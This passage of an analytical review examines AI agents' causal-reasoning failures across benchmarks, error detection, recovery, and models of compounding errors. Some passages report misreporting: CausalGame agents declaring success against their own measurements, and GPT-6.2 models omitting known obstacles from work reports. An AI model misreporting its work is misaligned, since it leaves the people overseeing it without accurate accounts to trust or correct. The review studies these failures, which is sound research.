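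The main difficulty is therefore getting the right evidence. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tested 13 models over 3,802 runs, in which agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome with a fixed budget for observations and interventions. Almost every failure came from a badly designed experiment, an untested candidate or a test too small to detect the effect, and very few came from misjudging conflicting evidence. With more budget and better tools, agents tested more candidates, but they still did not hold the other candidates fixed while testing one. Finding direct causes requires this control, because if A affects Y only through B, changing A alone will still change Y. Only an experiment that holds B fixed can show that A has no direct effect.

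Agents sometimes find strong evidence for the correct answer and still fail, as in about a third of the failed ACED-Query runs without a turn limit. Record-keeping also causes some of the failures in ACED-Repair. When Chen and colleagues showed agents the full history of their work instead of only their own notes, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate by 13 percentage points.

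A simple script did about as well as the best model at finding fixes. It ranks every control by its correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and adjusts the dose of the best one or two. With the same 15 experiments, the script fixed 51% of the worlds and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, and it never solved a world with competing causes or hidden subtypes. Still, its success shows that correlations can help in choosing what to test, even when they are a poor basis for a conclusion.

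*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) also found that a classical method outperformed language models, although the models were older. It scored agents on how accurately they identified the causal links among a set of variables, counting both false and missed links as errors. A standard algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for links drawn at random. The language models mainly claimed links that did not exist. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check on the benchmark's design, and the high score for random links shows that the design still needs adjustment.

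### Misleading records and small samples

In *CausalGame*, the agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven components. It can test 200 drones in up to ten deployments before submitting a design, and 1,000 drones then fly with the submitted design. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones with damaged antennas are therefore more likely to survive, and they make up most of the records the agent sees. Strengthening the antenna makes survival less likely, although it looks like the obvious remedy.

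None of the 30 models came close to the best possible survival rates, which ranged from 78% to 85% across scenarios. The top model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0%, while designs drawn at random averaged 52.0%. More computation did not help GPT-5.5, which reached 66.8% with its ordinary reasoning budget and 65.4% with the largest one. These models are older than the leaders in ACED, so the scores probably understate what the newest models could do.

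With the selection bias removed from the records, agents' average survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. The rise was a little smaller for models that received all the data at once and answered in one turn. *CausalGame* hypothesizes that early biased records lead an agent to choose deployments that produce more biased records.

Good designs seldom came with good explanations. Language-model judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. The judges agreed only moderately on these scores, but the scores predicted results in the final test, which the judges had no part in measuring. Among designs that survived 75% to 85% of the time in exploration, those from sessions credited with sound causal reasoning did 3.0 percentage points better in the final test than in exploration. The others did 4.5 points worse, presumably because many of them had been lucky in exploration.

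In 9.7% of the sessions in the antenna scenarios, the agent found a good design and then abandoned it. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 measured 70% survival with an antenna protection of 5 and then submitted a design with 10. Agents in ACED-Repair, by contrast, almost always kept a fix that worked. Sample size may explain part of the difference. An agent that spreads 200 drones over ten deployments tests 20 at a time, and a survival rate of 70% among 20 drones has a standard error of about ten percentage points. An experiment in ACED-Repair covers 400 units.

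In 39 sessions, the agent declared success although the survival rate it had measured was well below the winning threshold. Unlike in the bakery, the agent's own records already contained the evidence against its report.

### Explaining what has already happened

After an outage or an accident, an investigator usually cannot rerun the past and has to work out which of the recorded events were necessary for the outcome. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) isolates this task with small machines whose rules the model can read in full. One example is a program that handles proposed code changes. On the first day, the tests pass, a reviewer approves, and the program sends the change to review. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the program reports a hold. Neither input was necessary for the hold, though the failed tests look like its cause. Once a change is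 in review, the program reports a hold whatever the tests and the reviewer do.

Holzer and colleagues gave models two tasks on the same machines. In the simulation task, the model runs the machine forward from its inputs. In the attribution task, it names the smallest set of inputs that were necessary for a given output, where an input is necessary if the output would have changed had that input been different. DeepSeek R1 got 96.0% of steps right in the simulation task and 32.1% in the attribution task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent Claude model they tested, scored 82.6% and 32.8%. The prompt contained both the rules and the exact test for necessity, so missing information can't explain the gap.

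The attribution scores count only steps at which some input was necessary. If steps with no necessary input also count, DeepSeek R1's score rises to 69.8%. This figure is more comparable to the simulation score, but a model can inflate it by answering "none" at every step. Among models without extended reasoning, more than 94% of wrong answers named too many causes. Extended reasoning reduced that share to between 75% and 84%.

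### Diagnoses that contradict the analysis

Diagnosing faults in cloud services is a more realistic version of the same task. A fault in one component of a large service soon produces symptoms in others, and *root-cause analysis* means tracing the symptoms back to the fault. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, studied 640 attempts by a small model, Qwen3-4B, to diagnose incidents in a banking system. In every attempt, the model compared several candidates and considered how the fault might have spread. But in 68% of attempts its final answer departed from its own analysis of the spread, and in 76% it justified its choice by the size of an anomaly score. In one case, it traced the symptoms in a group of servers back toward the components that call them, but then named one of the servers as the cause because its memory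 use was high.

Part of the problem was the evidence the model received. The monitoring software flagged one server's memory use in 97% of periods when nothing was wrong, because routine cleanup makes memory use rise and fall every five minutes. The model could not have learned this from the prompt. The faulty component was among the flagged candidates in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%. Given prompts prepared in the same way, the large models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every requested detail right in only about 10.5% of incidents across three systems.

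A worked example of another incident with the same faulty component raised the model's share of correct first answers from 16% to 56%, mostly because the model copied the component's name. The share was only 21% when the component names were hidden. Lee and colleagues had more success when they added each alarm's normal frequency to the prompt and trained the model on the points where its reasoning split toward right and wrong answers. The small model then got every detail right in 48.7% of incidents on the banking system.

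Larger models also drop the correct explanation. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tested Qwen3.7-Plus with various sets of diagnostic tools. With the most accurate structured set, the model blamed the wrong component in 16.4% of cases. Depending on the tools, it had considered the true cause in 84% to 95% of its wrong diagnoses. This criterion is easy to meet, since an agent that looks at every component will have considered the true cause. Kwok and colleagues report a stricter measure on ten tasks they built from real users' faulty database queries. GPT-5 inspected everything on the path from the cause to the symptom and still named the wrong cause in 30% of attempts.

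In ACED-Repair and *Causal Discovery Bench*, by contrast, agents mostly made good use of the evidence they had, probably because the evidence was different. An agent that has just run a working fix has seen the output recover, while one with only logs has to choose between explanations that all fit reasonably well, and a large anomaly score is an easy way to choose.

The largest of these studies gives some idea of which habits go with wrong answers. Riddell and colleagues ran six open models through 48,000 simulated diagnoses and sorted the flaws in their reasoning into 16 types. Four were the clearest signs of a wrong answer:

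- settling on one hypothesis too early
- repeating the same steps without progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts

When one of these bad habits was present, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right. This is an association, and difficult incidents could produce both more bad habits and more wrong answers, so removing the habit might help less than the figure suggests.

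The models' diagnoses were often more accurate when Riddell and colleagues withheld the records of calls between services, which were noisy and numerous.

### How far the tests resemble real work

ACED-Repair gives its controls realistic names but assigns their causal roles at random, so irrigation may cause the problem in one greenhouse and be harmless in the next. This prevents a model from reciting what it has read about greenhouses, but it also makes real expertise useless. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), another test of causal intervention, even states in the task that names carry no information. A grower with a failing crop would check the irrigation early, and a model that has read about crops probably would too. The scores may therefore understate how well the same models would do in a real greenhouse, though nobody yet knows by how much. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds in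 which domain knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

Domain knowledge can also mislead, as it did in the shop by making the wrong conclusion more convincing. A plausible story is most dangerous when the true cause is not the expected one, and worlds with random roles are a reasonable test of what a model does in that situation.

In other ways the artificial worlds are easier than real work. The agent receives a complete list of controls with their usual ranges. Every experiment starts with fresh units, whereas a real shop has only one website, and a change made on Monday affects which customers come back on Tuesday. ACED-Repair also does not include changes over time, such as the end of the school holiday in the bakery example.

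Real incidents are also harder to grade. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) asked models to diagnose cloud incidents from written reports. Many official explanations have the form "A due to B", where A is a symptom already in the report. Models tended to repeat A and miss B, or to make up a plausible B. In one case, file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a system that distributes traffic. The model blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database", but still received a high score, partly because it correctly said that file uploads were failing.

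*Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent for large computing infrastructure, points out that an operational investigation starts from an incomplete symptom and has no equivalent of the test suite a programming agent can run. Logs may expire before anyone returns to the case. The official explanation, if there is one, often includes facts learned only later, and nobody establishes a definite cause for some incidents.

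## Why the mistake goes unnoticed

A wrong causal judgment can go unnoticed for four different reasons:

- No contrary evidence exists where the agent is looking. The bakery's order log contained no term-time days with the banner up, so nothing in the log could contradict the assistant.
- Contrary evidence exists, but nobody reads it. The shop's records had a column for traffic, and the agent never split the hours by it.
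- Someone reads the evidence but does not act on it. The agent in the shop could have written that busy hours are slower anyway, and then removed the feature all the same.
- The result of acting on the mistake seems to confirm it, as when the bakery's orders recovered after the banner came down.

More than one of these can apply to the same run, as they did in the bakery.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

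Wang and colleagues measured how often failed runs contained evidence against the mistake. They took 95 failed runs from public collections of failures by teams of cooperating agents. Magentic-One, in which one agent directs several specialists, produced 29 of them. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of "experts", produced 59, and the other seven came from a mix of systems. Most tasks were questions that required several steps of research.

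A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, any observation or message that contradicted the resulting error, and what the agents did with that evidence. Any entry that named a step had to cite a specific place in the run so that a reader could check it.

Faults typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run's length later. That left plenty of time for contrary evidence to appear, and it did in 68 runs (72%). In 32 of those, the evidence was already present when the fault entered.

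| Contrary evidence before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| None in the run | 27 |
| In an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Apparently never reached an agent | 1 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), the agents had the evidence but did not use it. They failed to mention it about twice as often as they acknowledged it and then ignored it. A language model processes everything in its context, so "unread" here can only mean that the evidence had no visible effect on what the agents wrote.

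The agent that renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", in a different collection of runs, also failed to respond to two observations that showed what had gone wrong. It spent 81 turns waiting for the wrong colleague, but the lack of a reply could not correct it, because a busy colleague wouldn't have replied either.

In 44 of the 95 runs, a checking step approved something wrong. Some checkers worked through the same inputs as the first agent and repeated its bad decision. Others correctly verified a solution to the wrong task, because the manager had passed on a garbled version of the question. Neither kind of checker looked at anything that could have contradicted the mistake.

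An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs. In 34 runs the agents responded to something, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, but none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The finding that no response removed the error is weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and traced each failure back to a fault that had lasted to the end of the run. If an agent had noticed the fault and fully corrected it, the run would usually have succeeded and would not be in the sample. This selection effect, like the one that fills the records in *CausalGame* with drones that survived, also inflates the 88%. The figures describe failed runs well, but they don't measure how often agents ignore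 contrary evidence in general.

Claude, the annotator, also had the information that every run had failed, which makes a contradiction easier to spot. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the evidence labels. They did compare where Claude located the fault with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. In most of the other runs, Claude had traced the fault further back, often to a plan that already contained the wrong assumption.

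Contrary evidence was more common in the Magentic-One runs (90%) than in the CaptainAgent runs (64%). The Magentic-One runs were much longer, with a median of 18 steps between fault and failure compared with five for CaptainAgent, so there were more chances for something to contradict the mistake. CaptainAgent's agents also invented facts more often. The trajectory may contain nothing that contradicts an invented fact, but a reader who looked for its source would find none.

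### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Rahman and colleagues included successful runs, so their data can give some idea of how often agents notice a mistake and recover from it. They analyzed 2,518 runs: 1,851 of computer use in a terminal, 565 of software repair and 102 of biological data analysis. The agents in the two larger groups used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so today's agents may well do better.

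For software repair and computer use, human annotators marked every step as correct or incorrect. A step was incorrect if it met three conditions:

- It committed the agent to something, and was not just a look at the environment.
- It was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, without the benefit of hindsight.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language-model judges then checked whether the agent acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. A run counted as recovered if the agent solved the task despite the mistake.

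After a first mistake, the agent failed to recover in 69.5% of runs, never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, and carried on regardless in 72.6%, either taking new actions or declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the *failure signature*. It occurred in only 13.7% of runs, below the roughly 19% expected if the three were independent (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726).

In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of runs but solved the task in 72%. An agent can see from a failing test that something needs to change, even if it never works out what it did wrong. In computer use, by contrast, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task in only 19% of runs.

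Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery in either computer use or software repair. In computer use, agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed the mistake and 16% when they had not. In software repair, there was no difference. In the pooled data, agents that noticed their mistakes seem less likely to recover. This is Simpson's paradox again, because most of the noticing happened in computer use, where recovery is rare.

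Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback from the environment. That is plausible, but software repair and terminal work also differ in other ways, including how hard the tasks are, and nobody reran the same tasks without the feedback. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on noticing and recovery as directional because they used smaller samples for these than for the rest of the study.

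Agents that noticed a mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. If agents rely on this feedback, they are likely to miss causal errors, which can lead to valid commands that return no error message, such as removing a harmless feature from a website.

We can't tell from the study how many of the mistakes were causal. Its list of failure types includes "misdiagnosed cause", but the two judges agreed too rarely on individual types for the share of mistakes given that label to be reliable. They agreed more often on broad families of failure, and reasoning and planning together accounted for 46% of first mistakes.

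The definition of an incorrect step also leaves out some silent causal errors. A false judgment counts as correct if it fits everything the agent has seen and a careful person would have made it too. An annotator would probably fault the bakery assistant for jumping to a conclusion, but not an agent that had checked every available record and been misled by all of them.

Annotators found no incorrect step in 588 runs, 43% of all the failures. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that built up gradually from several weak decisions. In some, the agent could equally have reasoned well from misleading evidence, and the labels don't distinguish between the two cases.

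### How failed runs end

Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed runs in software repair and computer use ended on a step that annotators marked as correct (83.5% in one of the paper's figures). They conclude that failed runs usually end as if they had succeeded.

The number should be compared with the overall share of correct steps, because most steps in failed runs are correct. About 44% of these failed runs contained no incorrect step, so they necessarily ended on a correct one. Of the runs that did contain a mistake, roughly 70% ended on a correct step, by my calculation from the published counts, while about 80% of all their steps were correct. The last step of a flawed run is therefore no more likely to look correct than any other step, and perhaps a little less likely.

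A run can also end in visible failure even if its last step was correct. The annotators judged only the agent's thought and action, so the final observation could still have been an error message. A run that hits its step limit can stop on a sensible action with the work obviously unfinished.

The 84.1% figure supports the more modest conclusion that anyone who judges a run by whether its last step was reasonable will miss most failures. But there is no sign that failed runs are especially likely to look successful when they end.

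### False confirmation

A mistaken agent may check its work and find the improvement it expected. Suppose the agent in the shop removes the feature at dusk. Five of the ten busy hours before the removal were slow, compared with only one of the ten quiet hours after it. The share of slow hours has dropped from 50% to 10%, a bigger improvement than the agent had predicted.

But traffic falls in the evening, so the share would have dropped from 50% to 10% whatever the agent did. This is *false confirmation*, a result that a false belief predicts and that would have happened anyway.

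How strongly a result supports a belief depends on how probable it would be if something else were true. If each hour has the same chance p of being slow, independently of the others, the probability of exactly one slow hour in ten is 10p(1 − p)⁹. That gives the last column below:

| Explanation | Chance that an evening hour is slow | Probability of one slow hour in ten |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was slowing the service | 15.7% | 34% |
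| The feature has no effect, and all hours are alike | 26% | 17% |
| The feature has no effect, and heavy traffic slows the service | 10% | 39% |

An agent that considers only whether the feature had an effect will compare 34% with 17% and conclude that the result favors its belief by two to one. When traffic is included as a possible explanation, the same result counts very slightly against the belief. The agent's check succeeds because it overlooks traffic, which is also why the agent blamed the feature in the first place.

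The original records were enough to find this out. They include 120 quiet hours with the feature on, and 10% of those were slow as well.

Better evidence will arrive the next day, when customers return and about half of the busy hours are slow again. If the feature had been the cause, the chance of five or more slow hours in ten would be only about 1%. But by then the agent has reported success and the run is over. If staff call the agent back at the end of every bad afternoon, each new "fix" will come just before a quiet evening and seem to work.

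Tools can also give false confirmation. Wang and colleagues found agents that had passed a placeholder to a tool, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. The tool really did return that message, but it was not evidence that the agent had the file.

False confirmation is harder to recognize when the action did some good, as in the repair tasks with two independent causes. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report how often such a misleading success ended an investigation.

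### Sound steps that do not support the answer

Someone who checks a reasoning trace line by line may find nothing wrong and still end up with a wrong answer. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, call this the *local-global gap*. A response is *locally sound* if the evidence and the earlier steps support every step that makes a claim. It is *globally sufficient* if it meets two further conditions:

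- Alignment (A): the reasoning pursues what the question asked.
- Closure (C): the reasoning, taken as true, establishes the answer that the model gives.

The gap occurs when a response is locally sound but condition A, condition C, or both fail.

In one example, a model had to say whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. It correctly found that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It noted that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

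Chu and colleagues had people judge 2,598 responses from three fairly small models to questions that require combining several facts. In 313 responses, the reasoning missed the question or failed to establish the answer. Of those, 145 (46.3%) consisted entirely of sound steps. They fall into three groups:

- *Answer decoupling* (69 responses): the reasoning establishes the right answer and the model gives another, as with the films.
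- *Path deviation* (51 responses): the reasoning pursues something other than what the question asked.
- *Incomplete reasoning* (25 responses): the reasoning is on the right subject but stops short of the answer.

A causal error can easily take the form of path deviation. Suppose the shop's agent writes down only that 39.1% of hours were slow with the feature on, that 15.7% were slow with it off, and that working out suggestions takes computing power. All three statements are true, but they show only that slow hours and the feature go together, and the shop wanted to know what was making the service slow. If the agent then answers "the feature", a reviewer who checks each line against the records will find no mistake.

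Programs that check claims against evidence have the same difficulty. Chu and colleagues tested three, each set to wrongly flag at most 5% of reliable responses. The best caught 40.8% of the responses with an unsound step but only 11.0% of those with a local-global gap. A model that judged only whether the reasoning stayed on the question did much better on path deviation, catching two thirds of the cases.

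Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Chu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with existing methods gave correct answers and took sound steps more often than the original models, but less often produced reasoning that fit the question and established the answer.

Unsound steps were still the more common problem, occurring in 539 responses. The questions were also easier than causal ones in an important respect, because Chu and colleagues kept only questions that the supplied evidence could settle. The records of a shop or a bakery may leave the cause open. The study shows that the gap exists and that standard checks miss it, but doesn't estimate how common it is in causal work.

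### What reaches the person in charge

A shop owner will probably read the agent's final report and not its trajectory. If the report leaves out an obstacle the agent ran into, the owner misses a clue that the agent had.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, these models, released in November 2026, failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models' system card, a safety report published with the release, describes both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

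In September, OpenAI had already decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

An unmentioned obstacle can hide a causal error, though it is not one itself. Suppose the shop's traffic data had been in a separate file that the agent could not open. If the report mentioned this, the owner would have an obvious question to ask. Otherwise, the owner would see only a confident diagnosis and a plausible explanation.

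Even a reader who sees the reasoning may not find the flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 800 people recruited online. Each participant saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's judgment of whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some participants got sound reasoning. The others got the same kind of reasoning, edited to contain one of three errors: a missing step or premise, a contradiction, or an invented detail. The researchers then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

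| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Estimated true detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Something missing | 39.4% | 28% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% |

The estimates in the last column adjust for false alarms by assuming that readers who missed the error still reported one 15.5% of the time, as readers did when the reasoning was sound. If a share d of readers truly detects the error, the reported share is then d + 0.155(1 − d), and solving for d gives the estimates.

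The low figure for missing material matters most here. The shop agent's reasoning leaves out traffic without contradicting or inventing anything, so a reader has to think of traffic unprompted to see that anything is wrong. The question's wording may partly explain the low figure, since some participants may have noticed a gap but not considered it a "factual or logical error".

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Compared with a neutral tone, confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40%. This estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the reduction may be fewer false alarms. The confident tone had no clear effect on how much readers said they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

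Readers who agreed with the model's judgment were somewhat less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). The correlation doesn't show whether agreement makes people less critical or finding an error makes them disagree. Either would be a problem if the shop owner had already suspected the new feature.

Giving the job to another model would not remove the weakness. Park and colleagues gave the same edited reasoning to models that can interpret images, and these models also caught contradictions and invented details far more reliably than missing material. The researchers also examined unedited reasoning from six such models and found that missing material was the most common flaw.

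Making moral judgments about pictures is very different from diagnosing a website, and an engineer who knows the shop might think of traffic immediately. But the participants had one short piece of reasoning to read and were asked directly whether it contained an error, an advantage the shop's owner would lack.

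## What compounding means and when it happens

People often say that errors "compound" over a long task, and they can mean three different things:

- *More chances to err.* A longer run has more steps, and any of them can go wrong. The mistakes need not have anything to do with each other.
- *One error persisting.* The bakery assistant made a single false judgment on Friday, and its report on Tuesday still rested on it.
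- *One error causing others.* Having blamed the feature, the shop's agent might misread a quiet evening as an improvement and then recommend removing similar features elsewhere.

A count of wrong steps mixes errors carried forward from earlier steps with new ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) separates them in a task where a model must track a situation as a text describes a series of changes. Sometimes the model carried an earlier error forward, and sometimes it changed a correct entry to a wrong one although the text described no change. Both became much more common in later steps. The model also occasionally returned to the right entry by accident, so even some of its correct answers came from poor memory.

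### The product argument

The best-known argument about long tasks concerns only the first meaning. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance drops below half at step 69. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same calculation for a puzzle with 1,023 moves, where an error rate of 0.1% per move leaves a 36% chance of a perfect solution.

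*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the argument as a theorem. If each of N steps fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is correct exactly when all N steps are, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each step may fail, and the chance is the same every time.
2. Failures are independent of each other.
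3. Any failure ruins the result.
4. The agent never corrects anything.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but every one of the premises is doubtful for real agents.

### Is the failure rate constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the argument to agents, measuring a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, it has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. This model fitted data from the research organization METR about as well as METR's own curve did.

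Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). Here S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The risk of failure stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, so the risk seemed to fall as a task went on.

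But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like this can't show what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk at every step and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step. After ten steps, most of the runs still going well are on low-risk tasks, and the average risk among them is 3.5%. After 50 steps it is 1.1%. The average falls even though the risk on each task stays the same.

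Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. In Zhao's model, if the risk within each task is constant, two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If they both succeed more often than that, the risk is rising. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of falling risk for any model and signs of rising risk for each of the five strongest models in an earlier data release. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

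Compounding errors would make risk rise, but rising risk could also mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao's data fit both explanations, and the whole analysis relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

Some steps in a run also matter more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the reliability of a long text depends on a few decision points, not on every word. If only five of 100 steps matter and each is 99% reliable, the chance of success is 95%, compared with 37% if all 100 matter. This is less reassuring for causal errors, because deciding what caused a problem is likely to be one of the steps that matter, and agents are far below 99% reliable at it when they have to investigate for themselves.

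### Dependent failures and the chain rule

The chance of a flawless run is an exact product even when failures depend on each other, provided the factors are conditional probabilities. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, use this *chain rule* for questions that require several facts in sequence. If Sₖ means that step k is right, then:

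P(all N steps right) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(S_N | S₁, …, S_N₋₁)

Each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were, so the formula doesn't depend on what happens after a mistake. If two agents have the same chance of making their first mistake at each step, they are equally likely to have a flawless run, even if one does much worse than the other after a mistake.

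The overall share of wrong steps is therefore the wrong figure to use in the product, because it includes steps taken after a mistake. In an extreme case, 1% of 100-step runs are wrong at every step and the rest are flawless. Then 1% of all steps are wrong, and the simple product predicts that 37% of runs will be flawless, when in fact 99% are.

If success requires every step to be right, a run has already failed at its first error, so making later steps harder can't lower the success rate further. For a given overall share of wrong steps, clustering the errors leaves more runs with none, which raises the success rate above the simple product of per-step accuracies. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* wrongly treats that product as an upper bound, on the grounds that an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce the success rate.

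The conditional probabilities can also get worse over time. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models simple repetitive tasks and found that accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero faster than a constant error rate would allow. The paper concludes that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That may be true, but because one wrong step makes the whole sequence count as wrong, the sharp drop shows that longer sequences are harder even for a model that has made no mistakes so far. It doesn't show that one mistake leads to another.

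### Mistakes that do not ruin the result

The third premise, that a run succeeds if and only if it contains no mistakes, is wrong in both directions. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 44% of the solved software repair runs and 23% of the solved computer-use runs contained a mistake, while annotators marked no step as wrong in many of the failed runs. Even a perfect estimate of how often runs are flawless would therefore not give the success rate.

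Agents also correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and office software. The agents recovered from 725 (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate ranged from 46% to 66% for the three models in desktop and browser tasks, and was 33% for a fourth model in web tasks.

In 172 of the recoveries, the agent never visibly recognized the error. For example, an agent might flip back and forth between two product pages and eventually choose the right product.

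These are local recoveries, so the agent may still have failed the task. Many of the errors were easier to see than causal errors. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. Duan and colleagues counted a recovery only when there was observable evidence that the error was gone. Causal errors seldom leave such visible evidence, so agents probably recover from them less often.

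### How wrong steps cluster

Rahman and colleagues used their step labels to calculate how often a step is wrong after a right step and how often after a wrong one. These two rates are enough for a *two-state model*, in which the chance that a step is wrong depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a right one, and b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. Let p be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. Over a long run, bad spells must begin as often as they end:

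(1 − p) × a = p × (1 − b), so p = a / (a + 1 − b)

A bad spell ends at each step with probability 1 − b, so it lasts 1 / (1 − b) steps on average. Likewise, a good spell lasts 1 / a steps on average.

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a right step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps in the model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
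| Actual share of wrong steps | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average bad spell in the model | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average good spell in the model | 33 steps | 19 steps |

In this model, errors cluster, but the share of wrong steps levels off within about five steps. Only 1% of bad spells in software repair and 7% in computer use last longer than that.

The close match between the model's shares and the actual ones only weakly supports the model. In almost any record of this kind, bad spells begin about as often as they end, so the two shares would nearly agree even if the model were wrong in other ways. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits related models to agents' runs, warns that the results of such models are meaningful only if the data pass a separate test of fit.

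The share of runs with no wrong step is a better test. The runs averaged about 30 steps, so the model predicts that roughly 0.97³⁰ = 40% of software repair runs and 0.947³⁰ = 20% of computer-use runs would be flawless. The actual shares were 54% and 55%. Differences in length explain some of the gap, since short runs are more often flawless. But the gap also suggests that mistakes are concentrated in certain runs, probably those with harder tasks.

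### Does one mistake cause the next?

Rahman and colleagues say that an error "spreads", because a step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step is wrong. This is a causal claim based on an association, and task difficulty is an obvious confounder.

Suppose that agents make mistakes independently, but at 1% of steps in 90 runs out of 100 and at 40% of steps in the other ten. If the runs are equally long and are pooled, 33% of the steps that follow a wrong step will be wrong, compared with 3.5% of those that follow a right one. This looks much like real data from software repair, although no mistake in the example affects another.

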